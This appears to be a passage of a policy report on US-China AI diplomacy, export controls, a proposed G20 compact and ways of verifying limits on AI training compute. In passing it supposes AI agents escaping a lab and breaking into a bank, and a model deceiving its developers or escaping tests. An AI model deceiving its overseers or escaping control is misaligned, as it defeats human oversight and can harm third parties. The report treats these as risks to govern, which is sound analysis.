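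Controls could still make a slowdown last longer. In the earlier example, working at half speed uses up a three-month lead. If a shortage of chips slows the independent outsiders by a fifth, they need ten months instead of six to catch up, and the delay rises from three months to five.

But controls only affect how fast a laboratory works. They do not require it to test its models or to keep them from escaping. They may even give it another reason to publish weights, as a chip shortage does for Moonshot.

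Export controls also add to the distrust that cooperation would have to overcome. Chinese commentators already treat the controls as evidence that Amodei's slowdown is a way to contain China. In November the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries, and Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to closed and exclusive circles drawn on ideological lines, as 曾 (2026) reports in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, from China News Service. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the two governments should leave export controls out of their AI talks and stick to shared technical risks.

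This advice works for modest talks. The US government tightened the chip rules three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and the two still reached some agreement on AI. A mutual slowdown would be harder to separate from the controls, because Chinese laboratories would have to accept a slower pace while their rivals kept a large advantage in compute. Offering chips as a reward might be more promising. Under a plan by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, countries that join an agreement and accept inspection could gain access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A Chinese developer would then gain something by joining, though Washington would have to trust the inspectors.

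### What Trump and Xi agreed

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, but the talks stalled. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that both delegations include senior officials and technical experts next time.

Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) supported putting AI on the agenda because Chinese models would soon be as good as American ones at finding security flaws, and a misused model can do harm anywhere. Bessent said the aim was to keep such models away from "nonstate actors", according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. Both governments could easily share that aim. But Bessent also doubted that there would be any talks if China were ahead, and spoke of rolling out American values to the world, as Lawder reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI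 Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Such remarks are a poor way to attract a government that already suspects the United States of trying to contain it.

In September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, Chinese and US officials held talks on AI, which Xinhua called candid and constructive in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The visit produced a channel for the two governments to warn each other of serious incidents and a Super Intelligence Dialogue to discuss risks and benefits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs but cited analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

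The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese text, which appeared a day later, called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The difference in wording is trivial, but the two governments also have to agree on what counts as an incident, and they have not published a definition. They also have not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

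The channel could still be useful. If an American laboratory's agents escaped and broke into a Chinese bank, a prompt warning might persuade Beijing that the break-in was an accident. But a government can only pass on what its companies report. China's registration rules for AI services exempt internal research, so Beijing might not know that an unreleased model had escaped from a test in Hangzhou. For the channel to work well, both countries would need to require their own companies to report such incidents.

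### The missing November session

The two governments had scheduled the next round of the Dialogue for November. On the 10th Bessent said that Trump's coming meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the Dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

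The leaders met on 19 November. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a separate session of the Dialogue or any exchange of testing methods. The Dialogue may have met privately, but it has no public results.

BigGo Finance reports that Trump said in Shenzhen that he and Xi both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed a definition. Bessent reported a more specific result, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This extends a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This result concerns armies and does not limit what DeepSeek or Moonshot may build. Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

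The three-way meeting between Trump, Xi and Putin set a discouraging precedent because their joint declaration included nothing about talks to reduce nuclear weapons. China has always rejected such talks because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the US and Russia, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, so it could refuse Amodei's speed limit on the same grounds.

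Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Neither government has ruled it out. Xi said in Washington that AI should always remain under human control. On 28 September Guo Jiakun, who had complained of fear-mongering two weeks earlier, said China was willing to continue the talks but wanted the United Nations at the centre of global rules (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

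### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies, in 2027. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed using the presidency to seek an agreement, the Manchester Compact, that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four subjects for the compact: human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

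The United States, China and France all belong to the G20, so the compact could involve the government of every developer in the table near the start of this report. It would also give China a forum that the United States does not run. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot punish a member, and Burnham did not propose a limit on speed. Disclosure may be the most useful part, because if governments agreed on which incidents companies must report, they would also define what the channel between the United States and China is for.

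### Scientists who already talk

Senior Chinese and Western scientists have met since October 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The leading figures include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI who work in Canada, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Chinese scientists therefore supported a limit on self-improving AI two and a half years before Amodei's essay.

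Most participants are academics and policy experts, but a few run companies. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, signed the Beijing statement as an individual, and it did not commit his company to anything. Dawn Song, then a Berkeley professor and now a vice-president at Meta, also signed. The heads of DeepSeek and Moonshot do not appear to have taken part.

The laboratory heads seem to meet politicians more often than they meet Chinese founders. Altman, Zuckerberg, Musk and Jensen Huang attended the White House dinner for Xi in September, according to ABC News. The day before, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks. Neither event substitutes for a private conversation between Amodei and Liang Wenfeng.

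Such a conversation could build some trust, but it would provide only weak control. Liang cannot agree to a slowdown without Beijing, and the Soviet delegates at Asilomar showed how much a friendly scientist may have to conceal. Meetings between scientists are better at producing technical definitions that governments can use later. A negotiator who wants to know what "improve itself without human approval" might mean in practice can ask people from both countries who have already argued about it.

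### What inspectors could confirm

Governments that distrust each other will want to check for cheating. Singer describes the science of verification as "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's plan is unusually detailed. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone elsewhere caught up, so the agreement is meant to include every country.

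The plan goes much further than pacing, but pacing would need many of the same checks. Training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would be illegal, and those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so training it again would be illegal under the plan.

Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Tracking new chips should be easier because few factories can make them.

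A rough calculation shows why the limit is so low. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job might use half of that. To reach 10²⁴ operations, 16 chips would need

10²⁴ / (16 × 5 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds

or about four years. A hidden site with 1,600 chips, costing perhaps $50 million, could do it in about two weeks. Inspectors could therefore afford to miss a few chips in a university basement, but missing one modest data centre could defeat the agreement.

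Scher and colleagues acknowledge that counting operations has another weakness. As training methods improve, developers can make a more capable model with the same number of operations. The plan would therefore also restrict some research, which inspectors would find much harder to detect than a building full of chips.

Inspectors would also have to tell whether chips were training a new model or running an existing one. Reinforcement learning makes this harder, because a model being trained this way spends much of the time attempting tasks, as it would for customers. A rule that covered only the first stage of training would have missed the work behind Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices built into chips will eventually help, but until then inspectors would need continuing physical access.

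The table shows how the difficulty varies with the promise.

| Promise | What could help confirm it | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a set size | Chip records, electricity use, inspectors in data centres | Whether inspectors can find every large hidden site |
| Chips only run existing models | Physical inspection, and later devices in the chips | Whether inspectors can recognise reinforcement learning |
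| A new model waits before helping to build the next | Access to a company's logs and staff | Whether a Chinese laboratory would admit outsiders, or an American one Chinese inspectors |
| Humans take part in major military decisions | Mainly intelligence gathering | Whether any outside check is possible |

A ban on large training runs is easier to check than a slower pace. Under a ban, any large run that inspectors find is a violation, whereas a company keeping to a slower pace may still train large models, just less often. To confirm that it is keeping to that pace, someone has to see how it uses its models internally. The evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic may learn to do this, but both companies invited them in.

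Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information, that the United States would give up its lead under their proposed agreement, and that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. The leaked information might include the methods that put a laboratory ahead, so inspection could help a rival catch up.

### What the founders can contribute

The founder network cannot bind an outside developer, but it can support the people who could. It has already helped put regulation on the agenda. When three rivals ask for oversight of their own products, they send Congress a strong signal, though critics suspect regulatory capture. They weaken that signal by backing three different regulators. The founders would be more persuasive if they supported a single bill that put the heaviest duties on their own companies, and such a bill would also bind Meta.

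They can also try out rules before anyone imposes them. Anthropic's 14-day wait could become law, much as the Asilomar precautions became a condition of research grants. If it works, legislators will know roughly how much it burdens developers and how evaluators can check it, and Meta will find it harder to call the rule impractical. American officials could also share that experience in the exchange of testing methods that Bessent promised.

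Chinese developers may be more interested in evidence than in a rival's standards. Anthropic's warnings will do little to persuade them while Amodei is asking Washington to deny them chips. The laboratories could instead share the tests that exposed dangerous behaviour, after removing anything that would help an attacker. If DeepSeek ran those tests and its own model deceived its developers or escaped, its engineers would have evidence they could accept without trusting Amodei.
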